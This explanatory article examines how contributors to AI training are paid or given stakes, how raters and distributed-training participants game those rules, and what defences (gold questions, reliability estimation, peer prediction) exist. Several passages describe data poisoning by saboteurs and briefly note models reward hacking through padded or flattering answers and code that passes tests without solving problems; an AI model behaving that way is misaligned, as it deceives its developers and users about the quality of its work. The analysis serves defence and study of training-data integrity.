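# Paying people or giving them a stake for training AI models: gaming by contributors, data poisoning and the defences

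## How do people get paid, or get a stake, for helping to train a model?

AI developers pay people to help train their models. Contractors rate chatbot answers, lawyers and physicists write hard problems and correct the model's attempts at them, companies sell documents, and on a few open networks strangers lend their computers to a training run in return for tokens. A contributor is any person or machine operator who supplies ratings, data, model outputs or computation for training. The requester runs the training, collects the contributions and pays for them. The requester wants a better model, but nobody can trace an improvement in the model to one person's afternoon of work. The requester therefore pays for something easier to measure, such as hours, finished tasks, passed checks or a drop in an error score. Contributors can then sometimes earn more by improving that measurement than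 by doing the work well.

### What contributors supply, and where it enters training

A large language model begins as a very long list of numbers called parameters. During pretraining, a program repeatedly adjusts these parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. The loss measures the model's error, and it falls as the model gives higher probability to the token that actually comes next.

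At this stage, requesters gather documents, taking much of the text from the open web and buying some of the rest. *A Survey on Data Markets* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) defines a data market as any mechanism that brings buyers and sellers of data together to trade, and counts query results and trained models among the goods. It also notes that, unlike land, labour and capital, data can be copied at almost no cost by whoever holds it.

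People can also contribute computation at this stage. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how participants spread over the internet pretrained a model of 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each participant copied the shared parameters θ, trained the copy for 30 steps on an assigned portion of text, producing parameters θ′, and uploaded a compressed version of the difference, Δ = θ − θ′. This difference, called a pseudo-gradient, is a proposed change to the model. The system averaged the pseudo-gradients of the selected participants and updated the shared parameters to θ − α × (average Δ), where α sets the size of the step. The requester in such a scheme has to judge each participant's work from the uploaded numbers, because it does not observe the training itself.

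After pretraining, a model continues text fluently but answers questions unreliably. Fine-tuning trains it further on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. For this stage, contributors write example answers for the model to imitate. They can also run a model themselves and submit its outputs, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems, and the requester trains on the correct ones.

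Judging an answer takes less time than writing one, so requesters also collect preference labels, which record that a person thought one answer better than another or gave an answer a thumbs up or down. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the labels are first used to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, r. Developers usually assume that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so equal scores give a probability of 50% and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Training finds the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. The main model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) says that the whole alignment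 signal comes from the set of labels. A systematic error in the labels can affect every answer through the reward model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on labelled pairs, without a separate reward model. Under RLHF's penalty, the best possible model satisfies an equation that links an answer's reward to the ratio between its probability under that model and its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. DPO substitutes this ratio for the score in the formula above, and training pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the rejected one's down. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses single answers marked good or bad instead of pairs, so it suits the thumbs up and thumbs down that ordinary users click. It can weight good and bad marks differently, an idea taken from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people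 feel losses more keenly than gains. With either method, the requester has no reward model to inspect for signs of bad labels before those labels reach the main model.

### Four payment rules

The simplest way to pay contributors is a fixed sum per task or per hour. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents to describe a current case, in which hundreds of contractors for OpenAI read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what the user wanted, and rate and criticise candidate replies. *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete*, Punto Informatico's Italian account of the story, reports that workers score four replies from 1 to 7 and give written reasons. It also reports that one North American worker earned more than $50 an hour through Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI laboratories.

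Hourly pay is common. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* counted 3,988 open roles that stated an hourly rate on 4 December 2026. Rates vary widely. Recruiters have advertised up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney and $170 for a specialist in condensed matter physics, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* puts Mercor's average at $111 and the average for AI trainers generally at $31.

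A second method ties pay to a quality check, in which the requester compares the work with a known answer, a reviewer's opinion or other people's answers. Make Tech Easier described how Yupp, a site where the public compared chatbots, gave more credits for better feedback. According to YesPress, Yupp closed in April 2026 after AI laboratories turned towards expert data. Experts are mostly paid by the hour, under the threat of losing pay or their contracts if their work falls short. The news site Bianet interviewed a communications specialist whose client cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for any that overran. Her colleagues worried that one poorly rated task would end their contracts. Dagens PS repeats the complaint of a worker who lost an account, and $3,000 in unpaid work, over an accusation of cheating that the worker denies. These individual testimonies do not establish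 how often platforms withhold money.

Software can check the work when a task has a definite answer. The project page *Bittensor Subnet 47* describes a system in which contributors fine-tune a small model and commit 10,000 rows of its outputs before they know which 320 the auditors will sample. The auditors recompute the scores before they accept an improvement.

Payment by measured improvement comes closer to what the requester is after. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, scored a pseudo-gradient by the loss on a random sample of text before applying it minus the loss after applying a scaled-down version of it:

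score = L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ)

A positive score means the contribution helped, at least on that sample, and participants in the run earned tokens according to a rating built on such scores. A 2026 contest, documented in Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I*, applied the same idea to whole models. Contributors on Bittensor, a blockchain network that uses token incentives to direct such work, kept training challengers to the current best model. A challenger replaced it only if it reduced the loss by a statistically robust margin. TAO Daily, an enthusiast site, reports that the test used 10,000 samples. Challengers won 203 of the 2,163 duels held between 2 June and 10 August.

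The last rule gives the contributor a stake, meaning tokens or shares tied to a model or a network. A stake can serve as a reward, a deposit that the holder may lose, or voting power, and Bittensor's token, TAO, serves as all three. The network continually creates new TAO and divides it among its projects based on how much TAO holders have staked on each, as Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing* explains. Validators, who score other people's work and so determine what those people are paid, must put tokens at risk. Holding TAO gives someone a stake in the network and its currency, not ownership of part of a trained model.

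### Why every rule pays for a proxy

An hourly rate buys time at a screen and a task rate buys completed forms. Neither depends on whether the contributor read both answers. Cai and Li have a simple formula for what goes missing. Let p be the share of people who would prefer the first of two answers, and let η, between 0 and 1, be a person's attentiveness. That person marks the first answer as better with probability

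1/2 + η(p − 1/2)

If 80% of people would prefer the first answer, a fully attentive rater picks it 80% of the time, a rater with η = 0.25 picks it 57.5% of the time, and a rater with η = 0 picks it 50% of the time. Cai and Li were writing about unpaid chatbot users, but the arithmetic also applies to paid raters. All three raters submit records in the same form, and if they are paid per task, they earn the same amount for each one.

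A quality check improves work only in the ways it measures. A time limit rewards speed, and a reviewer's rating rewards whatever the reviewer notices. Checks also cost money, so requesters check only a sample of the work, and contributors who can tell which items are tests can be careful only on those.

Scoring contributions by measured improvement has less obvious faults. Each score covers one sample of text at one moment, and Lidin and colleagues found that the same participant, following the same strategy, could get very different scores in adjacent rounds. They instead ranked participants against each other within a round. A fall in loss also does not prove who did the work, because a copied pseudo-gradient lowers the loss as much as the original. And a model can get better at predicting ordinary text on average while behaving badly on a few rare prompts missing from the sample.

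When people hold a stake, the proxy is the value of their holding, which depends on publicity, trading and other people's efforts as well as their own. How much a person already holds can also affect their earnings more than what they do. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), which analysed nearly two years of data from the Bittensor network, found that stake strongly predicted earnings and that performance scores were only weakly linked to them.

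Reward hacking by contributors means raising one's payment by exploiting the payment rule instead of supplying what the rule was meant to buy. In AI research, the phrase means that a model in training finds outputs that score well without being good, such as long and flattering answers that a reward model overrates, or code that passes the tests without solving the problem. In both cases, a measure becomes less reliable once someone or something optimises for it. The remedies differ, because a developer can retrain a model but has to deal with a contributor through pay, checks and contracts. Contributors can also read the terms, share tactics, open a second account or quit. Hacking by contributors can lead to hacking by the model. If hurried raters tend to click on the longer answer, the reward model will score length highly, and the main model will learn to pad its answers.

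### Motives, and how many people are behind them

Most gaming probably comes from people who want the same pay for less effort and have no opinion about how the model should behave. They click at random, always pick the first option, or submit an answer that takes almost no effort to get but can pass for considered work. The obvious example today is a chatbot's reply. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, covered the news about OpenAI's raters under a headline that they had cheated with AI. Money counters this motive if the requester makes careful work pay better than careless work, after allowing for the chance of getting caught.

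Other contributors want to steer the model towards a product, a political position or their own taste. They may read every answer closely and pass every attention test. Cai and Li's formula doesn't cover them, because η ranges from random choice to perfect diligence, and someone who deliberately marks the worse answer as better falls outside that range. Fines for careless work don't stop them. The requester needs a way of combining reports so that nobody gains from a false one, or a cap on how far any one person can move the result.

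A saboteur wants the model to get worse or the run to fail, and may be willing to lose money to achieve it. Lidin and colleagues describe the simplest attack on an open run, a single pseudo-gradient so large that including it even once wrecks the average. The sender's score drops only after the damage is done, so they rescaled every contribution to the same size before averaging. Steering and sabotage are both forms of data poisoning, which means supplying training contributions chosen to make the model behave in a way the contributor wants and the requester does not. A poisoner may not care about the pay, and in that case is not reward hacking.

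Requesters can seldom tell contributors' motives from the data. Lidin and colleagues point out that participants may send faulty work in good faith while trying to raise their rewards, and an update tuned too aggressively can look a lot like an attack. This is a reason to prefer defences that limit harm whatever the intention, even where most contributors are merely lazy.

The number of people acting together also matters. A lone contributor who misreports usually has to overcome an honest majority. A colluding group can agree on its answers in advance, which defeats any check that treats agreement between contributors as evidence of quality, but its members have to find one another, follow the plan and keep it secret. Sybil identities are several accounts that one person controls and presents as different people, which gives that person the influence of a group without having to organise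 one. If a requester asks five accounts to label the same pair of answers and keeps the majority verdict, someone who runs three of the accounts can decide every label and is paid three times for one judgement.

Identity checks work against Sybil identities but do little against collusion, because colluders are different people. The expert platforms have a barrier of this kind. Bianet describes a video interview with an AI avatar for applicants, and Mercor advertises an acceptance rate of 1% to 2%. Open networks deliberately have no such barrier. Lidin and colleagues let anyone register for their 2025 run on any hardware, so one operator could sign up several times and upload the same pseudo-gradient from each account. Because the designers could not prevent this at registration, they had to make it unprofitable.

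## Why does payment attract careless and machine-written work?

A contributor who earns a fixed sum for each accepted task can do the task carefully or hand in a cheap signal, such as a chatbot's reply passed off as considered work. Write w for the payment, p for the probability that the requester accepts the work, and c for what the work costs the contributor in time and trouble. Either way the contributor gains w × p − c on average, so careful work is the better bargain only if

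w × (p_careful − p_cheap) > c_careful − c_cheap

Suppose a task pays $10 and careful work costs the contributor $7.50. If the requester accepts careful work 95% of the time, the contributor makes an average profit of $2 per task. A chatbot's answer costs only $0.75, so cheating is more profitable than careful work if the requester accepts more than 27.5% of chatbot answers. If the requester accepts 90% of them, the cheat makes an average of $8.25 per task, about four times the honest worker's profit.

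Paying more discourages cheating up to a point. At $20 a task, a worker gains by cheating only if the requester accepts more than 61.25% of chatbot answers. But a higher wage helps only if the requester is more likely to accept honest work than a chatbot answer. If the requester cannot tell them apart, honest work earns no more than cheating at any wage. Checks such as gold questions, whose right answers the requester already knows, help by widening the gap between the two acceptance rates.

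Contributors who cheat also risk losing future work. Let V be what a contributor expects to gain from later tasks, and d the amount by which each act of cheating raises the risk of dismissal. The left side of the condition then grows by V × d. Suppose the requester accepts 90% of chatbot answers. The five-point difference in acceptance is worth only $0.50 on the $10 task, so V × d must exceed the remaining $6.25. If each act of cheating adds one percentage point to the risk, V must exceed $625, which is the profit on more than 300 careful tasks. Mistaken dismissals weaken the deterrent, because d counts only the extra risk that cheating brings, and that extra risk is small on a platform that often dismisses honest people.

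### Spam at Scale AI and dismissals on OpenAI's projects

Scale AI sells labelled data to AI developers, and its Bulba Experts project was meant to supply Google with work by specialists. Inc. magazine obtained internal documents about the project, and Landymore summarises the magazine's findings in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors submitted large amounts of gibberish, false information and reasoning written by a chatbot. Many were still paid, because Scale had too few people to track them down. A former manager said that nobody checked whether contributors had the degrees clients had asked for, and that Scale once added 800 spammers to a single team. Some of the people Scale caught came back using a VPN, which disguises where a connection comes from.

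Scale called the story inaccurate and said it had safeguards to remove spam before work reached a customer. Both accounts could be true, because filtering work before delivery protects the customer but does not deter a spammer who has already been paid.

AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts on Outlier (a Scale platform), CrowdGen and Prolific, which exists partly because these companies pay different wages in different countries. A banned contributor who can buy a new account loses little more than the price of that account.

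The firms that staff OpenAI's rating projects seem to punish cheating more harshly. Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors for *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, and two said people had lost their positions for using AI. One said it happened "all the time" and that nothing else would get a person removed as quickly. Mercor, which had hired two of the three, told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

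Catching contributors who submit chatbot text depends on human suspicion. Scale's supervisors were advised to run entries through a program that is supposed to detect such text, but a document Cox obtained forbids reviewers to use these detectors because they are unreliable. Reviewers look instead for repeated words, typical punctuation and suspiciously fast work, and they must not tell contributors what gave them away. These checks probably catch clumsy contributors. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* ("Inbreeding" in artificial intelligence) relays New Scientist's interviews with AI trainers. A woman it calls Alice said that only the most careless get caught, since anyone can ask a chatbot to avoid the usual signs. Another trainer, Bob, had used AI himself before his employer promoted him to find others doing it. His best evidence came from random screenshots, which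 showed ChatGPT open in another tab or folders with revealing names.

This evidence doesn't show how common such work is, because dismissals include only the people whom reviewers caught, and some projects have more than ten thousand contractors. It does suggest that low pay doesn't fully explain the problem, since OpenAI's raters can earn more than $50 an hour.

A fourth contractor told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one, to sabotage the models. The effort condition explains the random choices but not the deliberate ones, because finding the worst answer takes about as much reading as finding the best. This person was poisoning the data while being paid to rate answers, though they doubted that it mattered much when hundreds of others were rating too.

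### How often crowd workers use chatbots

Better numbers come from crowdsourcing sites, where researchers can watch what workers do. The first well-known estimate comes from *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023). The researchers gave a summarising task to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and used keystroke logs and a text classifier to estimate that 33% to 46% of them had used a language model. Chatbots are especially well suited to summarising, and the researchers warned against applying the figure to other tasks. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, a later experiment with 720 people, found that measures to discourage chatbots significantly reduced their use but did not end it.

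The amount of machine-written work depends heavily on the site used to recruit people. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) paid 250 people in the summer of 2025 to answer a survey about drones and privacy, and inferred chatbot use mainly from copying and pasting. They flagged fewer than 10% of respondents on Prolific, a site that recruits people for research, and more than 80% on Mechanical Turk. They had no independent proof that any given answer came from a chatbot, but misclassification is unlikely to explain such a large gap. They had admitted only people whose past work had an approval rate above 98%, so a high approval rate was evidently little protection against chatbot use on Mechanical Turk.

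In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) measured ChatGPT use from workers' chat histories rather than inferring it from typing patterns. The histories were donated by 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and the researchers matched them against 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it had contributed to only 1% of submissions, and 21 people produced 64% of the assisted ones.

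The same workers ran almost no financial risk by using AI. Researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions and 99.7% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also approved all 60 submissions in which the chat showed that the study had banned AI. With approval rates of 99.6% and 99.7%, the wage for a single task in the example above would have to exceed $6,750 before careful work paid better. If these workers cared only about money, they would have cheated nearly every time, but they hardly ever did.

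One likely reason for the 1% rate is that the effort of answering honestly is much closer to the effort of cheating in a typical survey than in the $10 example. Saying what you think of an advertisement takes a few seconds, and pasting the question into a chatbot may take longer. The data fit this to some extent, since assistance was more common in longer studies and among heavier ChatGPT users. It was also more common in better-paid studies, which casts doubt on higher pay as a solution. The other likely reason is that most people would rather not cheat. The records can't separate the two explanations, but the difference matters for AI training, because writing a hard physics problem with a worked solution takes an expert far more effort than answering a survey question. If the rate is 1% because honest survey answers are easy, it should be higher in AI training.

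Even for surveys, the 1% may be too low or too high. Sehgal and colleagues saw only ChatGPT use and could have missed other assistance, since three quarters of the donors also used another AI service more than once a month. But they had selected frequent users, which pushes the estimate up. Preference labels are not exempt from chatbot use either. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers, and 55% contained a chatbot's answer to a question about the worker's own attitudes, preferences or evaluations.

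### Timers, unpaid hours and vanishing projects

Contributors often say they take shortcuts because of how the work is organised. In The Spinoff's *I spent 18 months training generative AI* (2025), a freelance editor recalls a timer that started with every task. Anyone who ran out of time, sometimes because of a platform fault, could lose hours of work without pay. The editor's supervisor praised the quality of the work but passed on a complaint about its speed. Some colleagues began doing unpaid preparation before they started the timer. The hourly rate fell from $40 to $25 for a set number of minutes, and then to about $14 until time ran out.

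A timer of this kind directly affects the effort condition. It lowers the chance that careful work earns anything, but doesn't change the chance for a chatbot's answer, which takes only a minute.

Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* surveyed 160 data workers in the United States, who reported a median wage of $15 an hour. More than half of those who worked to an estimated task time thought it was often too short for accurate work, and 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they had inadequate training. The union is not a neutral source because it has a campaign to run, and 160 people are a small sample of a large workforce, but the complaint about time is specific and recurs elsewhere. Unpaid training is another recurring complaint. A British worker in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* had worked 36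 paid and 12 unpaid hours after three months, which took his earnings below the minimum wage.

Insecure work also shrinks V, because the threat of losing a job deters people less when the job may soon end whatever they do. The Spinoff's writer saw projects stop within days of a promise that they would last for weeks. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) reports that the outsourcing firm Sama announced more than 1,000 redundancies in Nairobi in April 2026 after Meta ended a contract. Alice, the trainer who said that only the careless get caught, told New Scientist that companies wanting quality data should offer quality contracts. She has an obvious interest in saying so, but the arithmetic supports her, because a requester that drops people without warning gives up its cheapest deterrent, the threat of losing future work.

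### Whether higher pay would be enough

Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) argue in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* that a platform that relies on money alone risks getting careless work. They accept that money can buy effort, and cite several studies that support this. But in their account, people who began with some interest in the work come to see it as something they do for the pay, and they look for the quickest way through it. The platform responds with bigger incentives and tighter control, which reduce their interest further. Splitting the work into tiny, repeated tasks speeds this up. Santy and colleagues point to Wikipedia and Reddit, where people write without pay and produce some of the most useful text that AI developers have.

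In a psychology experiment published in 1973, Mark Lepper and colleagues studied preschool children who already liked drawing. Some expected a reward for drawing, some got one as a surprise, and the rest got nothing. After the rewards stopped, the children who had expected one spent significantly less of their free time drawing than the others did. Judges also rated their pictures slightly lower. Edward Deci had argued in 1971 that when people experience a reward as control, it turns an activity they chose into an obligation.

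This is weak evidence about AI training. The main result concerns what children did after the rewards ended, but a requester cares about the work it gets while it is still paying. Only the slight drop in the quality of the pictures bears on that. The effect also requires some enjoyment for the money to displace. A physicist who likes inventing problems may have it, but a rater who has already compared hundreds of pairs of chatbot replies probably doesn't. One contractor who lost the job for using AI told Cox they "felt no joy in the work", which is equally consistent with the theory and with the job having been dull from the start.

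Santy and colleagues' conclusion that higher pay is not a complete remedy is better supported than their explanation for it. The simpler reason is that higher pay does nothing where reviewers can't tell good work from bad. Making tasks more engaging, as they propose, helps even when nobody is checking, because it makes careful work less burdensome.

### When the chatbot's answer is better

Some of this "cheating" may improve the data. Veselovsky and colleagues call language models "remarkable data annotators", and *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) cites a study by Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues in which, according to its title, ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers at annotating text. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, the quality of the answers fell. Carol, another of New Scientist's trainers, started using a chatbot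 to check her work against the guidelines because she was terrified of making a mistake and losing her income. She put everything through it only later. Santy and colleagues don't condemn AI use as such, but object to it when it replaces a person's own engagement with the task.

The objection is a good one for tasks with a right answer, because a correct label is correct whoever produced it. A requester that forbids Carol's first habit may get worse work. But a requester that wants a chatbot's labels can buy them for far less than $10 each and know which ones they are. When workers hide their use of a chatbot, the requester can't tell which labels are machine-made, and gets machine text where it was counting on something else. Fears that training on such text will make models collapse look overdone here. Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham told New Scientist that even 10% human data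 would prevent it.

Preference labels are different because they are meant to record what people prefer, which a chatbot can only guess. Its choices are also easy to change. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had fifteen language models choose between pairs of answers and then pressed them to switch. Across the thirteen models with clean results, the median model switched 91% of the time.

### Answers with no preference behind them

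A person can read both answers, use no chatbot, and still submit a label that means very little, because they had no preference until they were asked for one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for this in two public datasets where people had scored chatbot answers or the harmfulness of prompts on a 100-point scale. They compared pairs of very similar items rated by the same person and counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. By that measure, 20% of the pairs in one dataset and 36% in the other were inconsistent. One rater saw the same exchange three times, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in return, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

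Ghafouri and colleagues argue that careless clicking alone doesn't explain the inconsistency, because it persists among people who pass attention checks and varies with the wording and subject, whereas inconsistency from random clicking would not. They also found that the less consistent raters judged prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, and that removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

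That figure shows how much the verdicts depend on whose ratings a requester counts, but not whether the new verdicts are right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model. Part of the pattern could come from the scale, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves.

Wu tested the same suspicion directly on people. Fifty Prolific workers read pairs of AI answers, chose the better answer in each pair and then explained their choice on a new page. Four times per person, that page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. The participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer, which contained a factual error, as "specific and accurate".

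Failing to notice a swap is weaker evidence than it seems. The page did not show the two answers side by side, and people tend to trust a form that tells them what they clicked. Some participants gave reasons that matched their original choice, so some of their original preference remained. The workers' agreement with the existing labels on the same pairs may be stronger evidence, since it was only 56%, when coin tosses would agree 50% of the time.

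Dismissing cheats doesn't fix labels like these, and higher pay can't give someone an opinion about "Hello". A requester could add a "no preference" button, and survey researchers have found that a "don't know" option changes the pattern of answers dramatically. But if choosing "no preference" pays as much as a considered choice, it becomes the easiest way to get paid, and if it pays less, people with no preference have a reason to make one up.

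## How can contributors be checked and paid when there is no known right answer?

A requester that cannot mark every answer can mix in gold questions, which it can already answer, and judge each contributor on those. Suppose every question has a yes/no answer, a careful worker gets 90% right, and a careless one guesses. With five gold questions and a pass mark of four, 92% of careful workers pass, but so do 19% of guessers. With 20 gold questions and a pass mark of 15, 99% of careful workers pass and only 2% of guessers.

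The requester can pay a bonus to workers who reach the pass mark. Suppose answering a batch of 100 questions carefully costs a worker $20 more in time and trouble than guessing. Care is then worthwhile only if the bonus, multiplied by the difference between a careful worker's chance of passing and a guesser's, exceeds $20. The bonus has to be about $27 if the batch contains five gold questions, but only about $21 if it contains 20, because guessers then hardly ever pass. But with 20 gold questions, a fifth of the worker's basic pay goes to questions whose answers the requester already knew.

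The contract works only while workers can't tell which questions are gold. A worker who recognises all 20 can answer those carefully and guess the other 80, which cuts the cost of their effort from $20 to $4. Workers can spot gold questions because they repeat. Suppose a requester has 200 of them, puts 20 in every batch of 100, and gives each of its 10,000 ordinary questions to five people. If ten workers compare their batches, about 61% of each worker's gold questions will appear in at least one of the other nine batches, against about 6% of the ordinary ones. Gold questions also tend to have unusually clear answers, since the requester had to be sure of them. It is safer to wait until the work is in, then pick ordinary questions at random and pay an expert to answer them. Workers then have nothing to recognise, although the expert's time may cost more than theirs.

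Neither version does much to catch workers who use chatbots. A worker who pastes in the answers of a chatbot that is right 85% of the time passes the 20-question test 93% of the time. Many preference labels also have no right answer to test against. A requester can write a pair in which one reply is plainly worse, but this catches only people who aren't reading.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

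In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate each worker's reliability from the answers alone. The method first treats the majority answer to each question as correct and calculates how often each worker disagrees with it. It does this separately for each kind of question, because a person may miss many toxic comments but rarely flag a harmless one. It then re-estimates the probable answer to each question, giving more weight to workers with fewer apparent errors, and repeats both calculations until the results barely change.

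Weighting answers by each worker's accuracy can give much better results than a majority vote. Suppose three workers are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely before anyone answers. If the best worker answers "yes" and the other two answer "no", the probability of getting those answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the truth is "yes" and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it is "no". "Yes" is therefore 80% likely, even though most workers answered "no".

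The calculation assumes that workers make their mistakes independently. People who guess at random satisfy this assumption, and the program can usually spot them because their answers don't consistently match anyone else's. The calculation fails when a careless majority all make the same mistakes. Suppose three of five workers paste in answers from one chatbot that is right 70% of the time, while the other two work honestly and are right 90% of the time. The three always agree, so their answer always wins the first vote and the program rates them as perfect. The honest workers match that answer only 66% of the time, so the program rates them as poor. Repeating the calculation won't correct this, because the data contain no evidence of which group is right.

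### Paying for informative answers

Peer prediction pays workers according to how their answers compare with other workers' answers. The simplest version pays two workers whenever they give the same answer to the same question, but this can reward them for not reading when one answer is much more common than the other. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of comments of which only 5% are toxic. If careful raters label any comment correctly 90% of the time, two of them agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of comments. A rater who reads nothing and always answers "not toxic" agrees with a careful partner 86% of the time, because that is how often the careful partner says "not toxic". If both raters always answer "not toxic", they agree and are paid every time.

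The correlated agreement mechanism, which Victor Shnayder and colleagues described in 2016, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that would have occurred anyway. A worker gains a point if their answer matches a partner's answer to the same question, and loses a point if it matches the partner's answer to a different question, drawn at random. Careful raters label 14% of comments "toxic", including some by mistake, so their answers to unrelated comments match with probability 0.14² + 0.86², or 75.9%. The results per 100 comments are as follows.

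| Worker's strategy | Partner's strategy | Matches on the same comment | Matches on different comments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 82 | 75.9 | 6.1 |
| Always "not toxic" | Careful | 86 | 86 | 0 |
| Always "not toxic" | Always "not toxic" | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Random clicking also scores zero on average. Careful raters score above zero because their ratings match more often when they rate the same comment than when they rate different ones, and they can only achieve that by reading the comments.

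When a question has more than two possible answers, the mechanism counts two workers' answers as agreeing if that pair occurs on the same question more often than by chance. On a scale from 0 to 4, one worker's 3 and another's 4 might qualify. The requester can estimate which pairs of answers qualify from the answers collected. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser's original peer prediction scheme of 2005 was harder to use because the requester had to know in advance how workers' answers were related.

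The scores are small and noisy, so they are hard to use as wages. To cover the $20 of extra effort in the earlier example, the requester would have to pay about $3.30 for each of the 6.1 points. If the requester draws one comparison question for each answer, a careful worker's pay for a batch of 100 would typically vary by chance by about $16 in either direction. Using many comparison questions reduces that to about $11. Some careful workers' pay would still be negative, so the requester would have to add a basic wage.

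Honest workers also earn a reward only if other workers are honest. If every possible partner guesses, a careful worker's answers don't predict theirs, so the careful worker scores zero too.

Preference labels raise a more serious objection. Suppose that one rater in five has exactly the opposite taste to the rest. Two raters with opposite tastes each lose as much when paired as they would have gained with a like-minded partner. A minority rater is paired with someone from the majority four times out of five, and so averages less than zero, which is worse than random clicking. The requester would therefore be paying people to hide unusual tastes, even if it wanted to learn about them. The theory avoids this case by assuming that workers are alike.

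In the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, each person gives their own answer and predicts how others will answer. The method rewards accurate predictions and answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. It works without a series of similar questions, but every contributor has to answer a second question.

Peer prediction can also score written answers, including those of machines. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, had a small language model estimate how likely one participant's answer was, before and after it read another participant's. The second participant's score was

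log P(first answer, given the second) − log P(first answer)

so an answer earned more the better it helped to predict other people's. Using such scores to train an eight-billion-parameter model, they recovered most of the truthfulness it had lost in an earlier round of malicious fine-tuning, even when the scoring model had only 135 million parameters. They also proved that honest answers form an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays more, if all the participants begin with the same beliefs about how answers are related. A large and varied group makes the result approximately true even when beliefs differ. But each participant in this theorem has only their own answer to report or distort. Crowd workers have a further option, which is to copy from a source that everyone else can also reach.

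### When workers share a chatbot

Workers who copy from the same chatbot undermine correlated agreement more than workers who always answer "not toxic", because the chatbot's answers vary from one comment to the next. Suppose the chatbot labels 80% of comments correctly and gives every worker the same answer. Two workers who paste its answers agree on all 100 comments. Because the chatbot marks 23% of comments as toxic, their answers to different comments match only about 65 times in 100. Each worker scores the difference, 35 points, which is nearly six times as much as a careful worker with a careful partner.

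If one person pastes while everyone else works carefully, the paster scores 4.6 points and the careful workers score 6.1. Once about 5% of the other workers are pasting too, pasting scores higher than careful work, even without counting the effort it saves.

Zhang and colleagues fix this by having the requester also ask a chatbot the questions, group them by its answers, and compare workers only within a group. In the example, someone who pasted the chatbot's answers said "toxic" to every comment in one group and "not toxic" to every comment in the other. Within a group, their answers match another worker's just as often on different comments as on the same one, so their score falls to zero. Two careful workers still earn 5.5 points, because they tend to agree about which of the chatbot's labels are wrong.

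In symbols, write a(q) for the worker's answer to question q and b(q) for the partner's. The requester picks a second question, q′, to which its chatbot gave the same answer, k, as it gave to q. The worker's score is

T(a(q), b(q), k) − T(a(q), b(q′), k)

Here T(h, l, k) equals 1 if workers give the answers h and l together on the same question more often than chance would produce among the questions in pile k, that is, if P(h, l | k) > P(h | k) × P(l | k). Otherwise it equals 0. The worker's final score is an average over many such pairs of questions, with each pile weighted by its size. If everyone reports honestly, the expected score is proportional to

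Σ P(k) × Σ |P(h, l | k) − P(h | k) × P(l | k)|

where the first sum runs over the piles and the second over all pairs of answers. This quantity measures how much two workers' answers reveal about each other beyond what the chatbot's answer already revealed.

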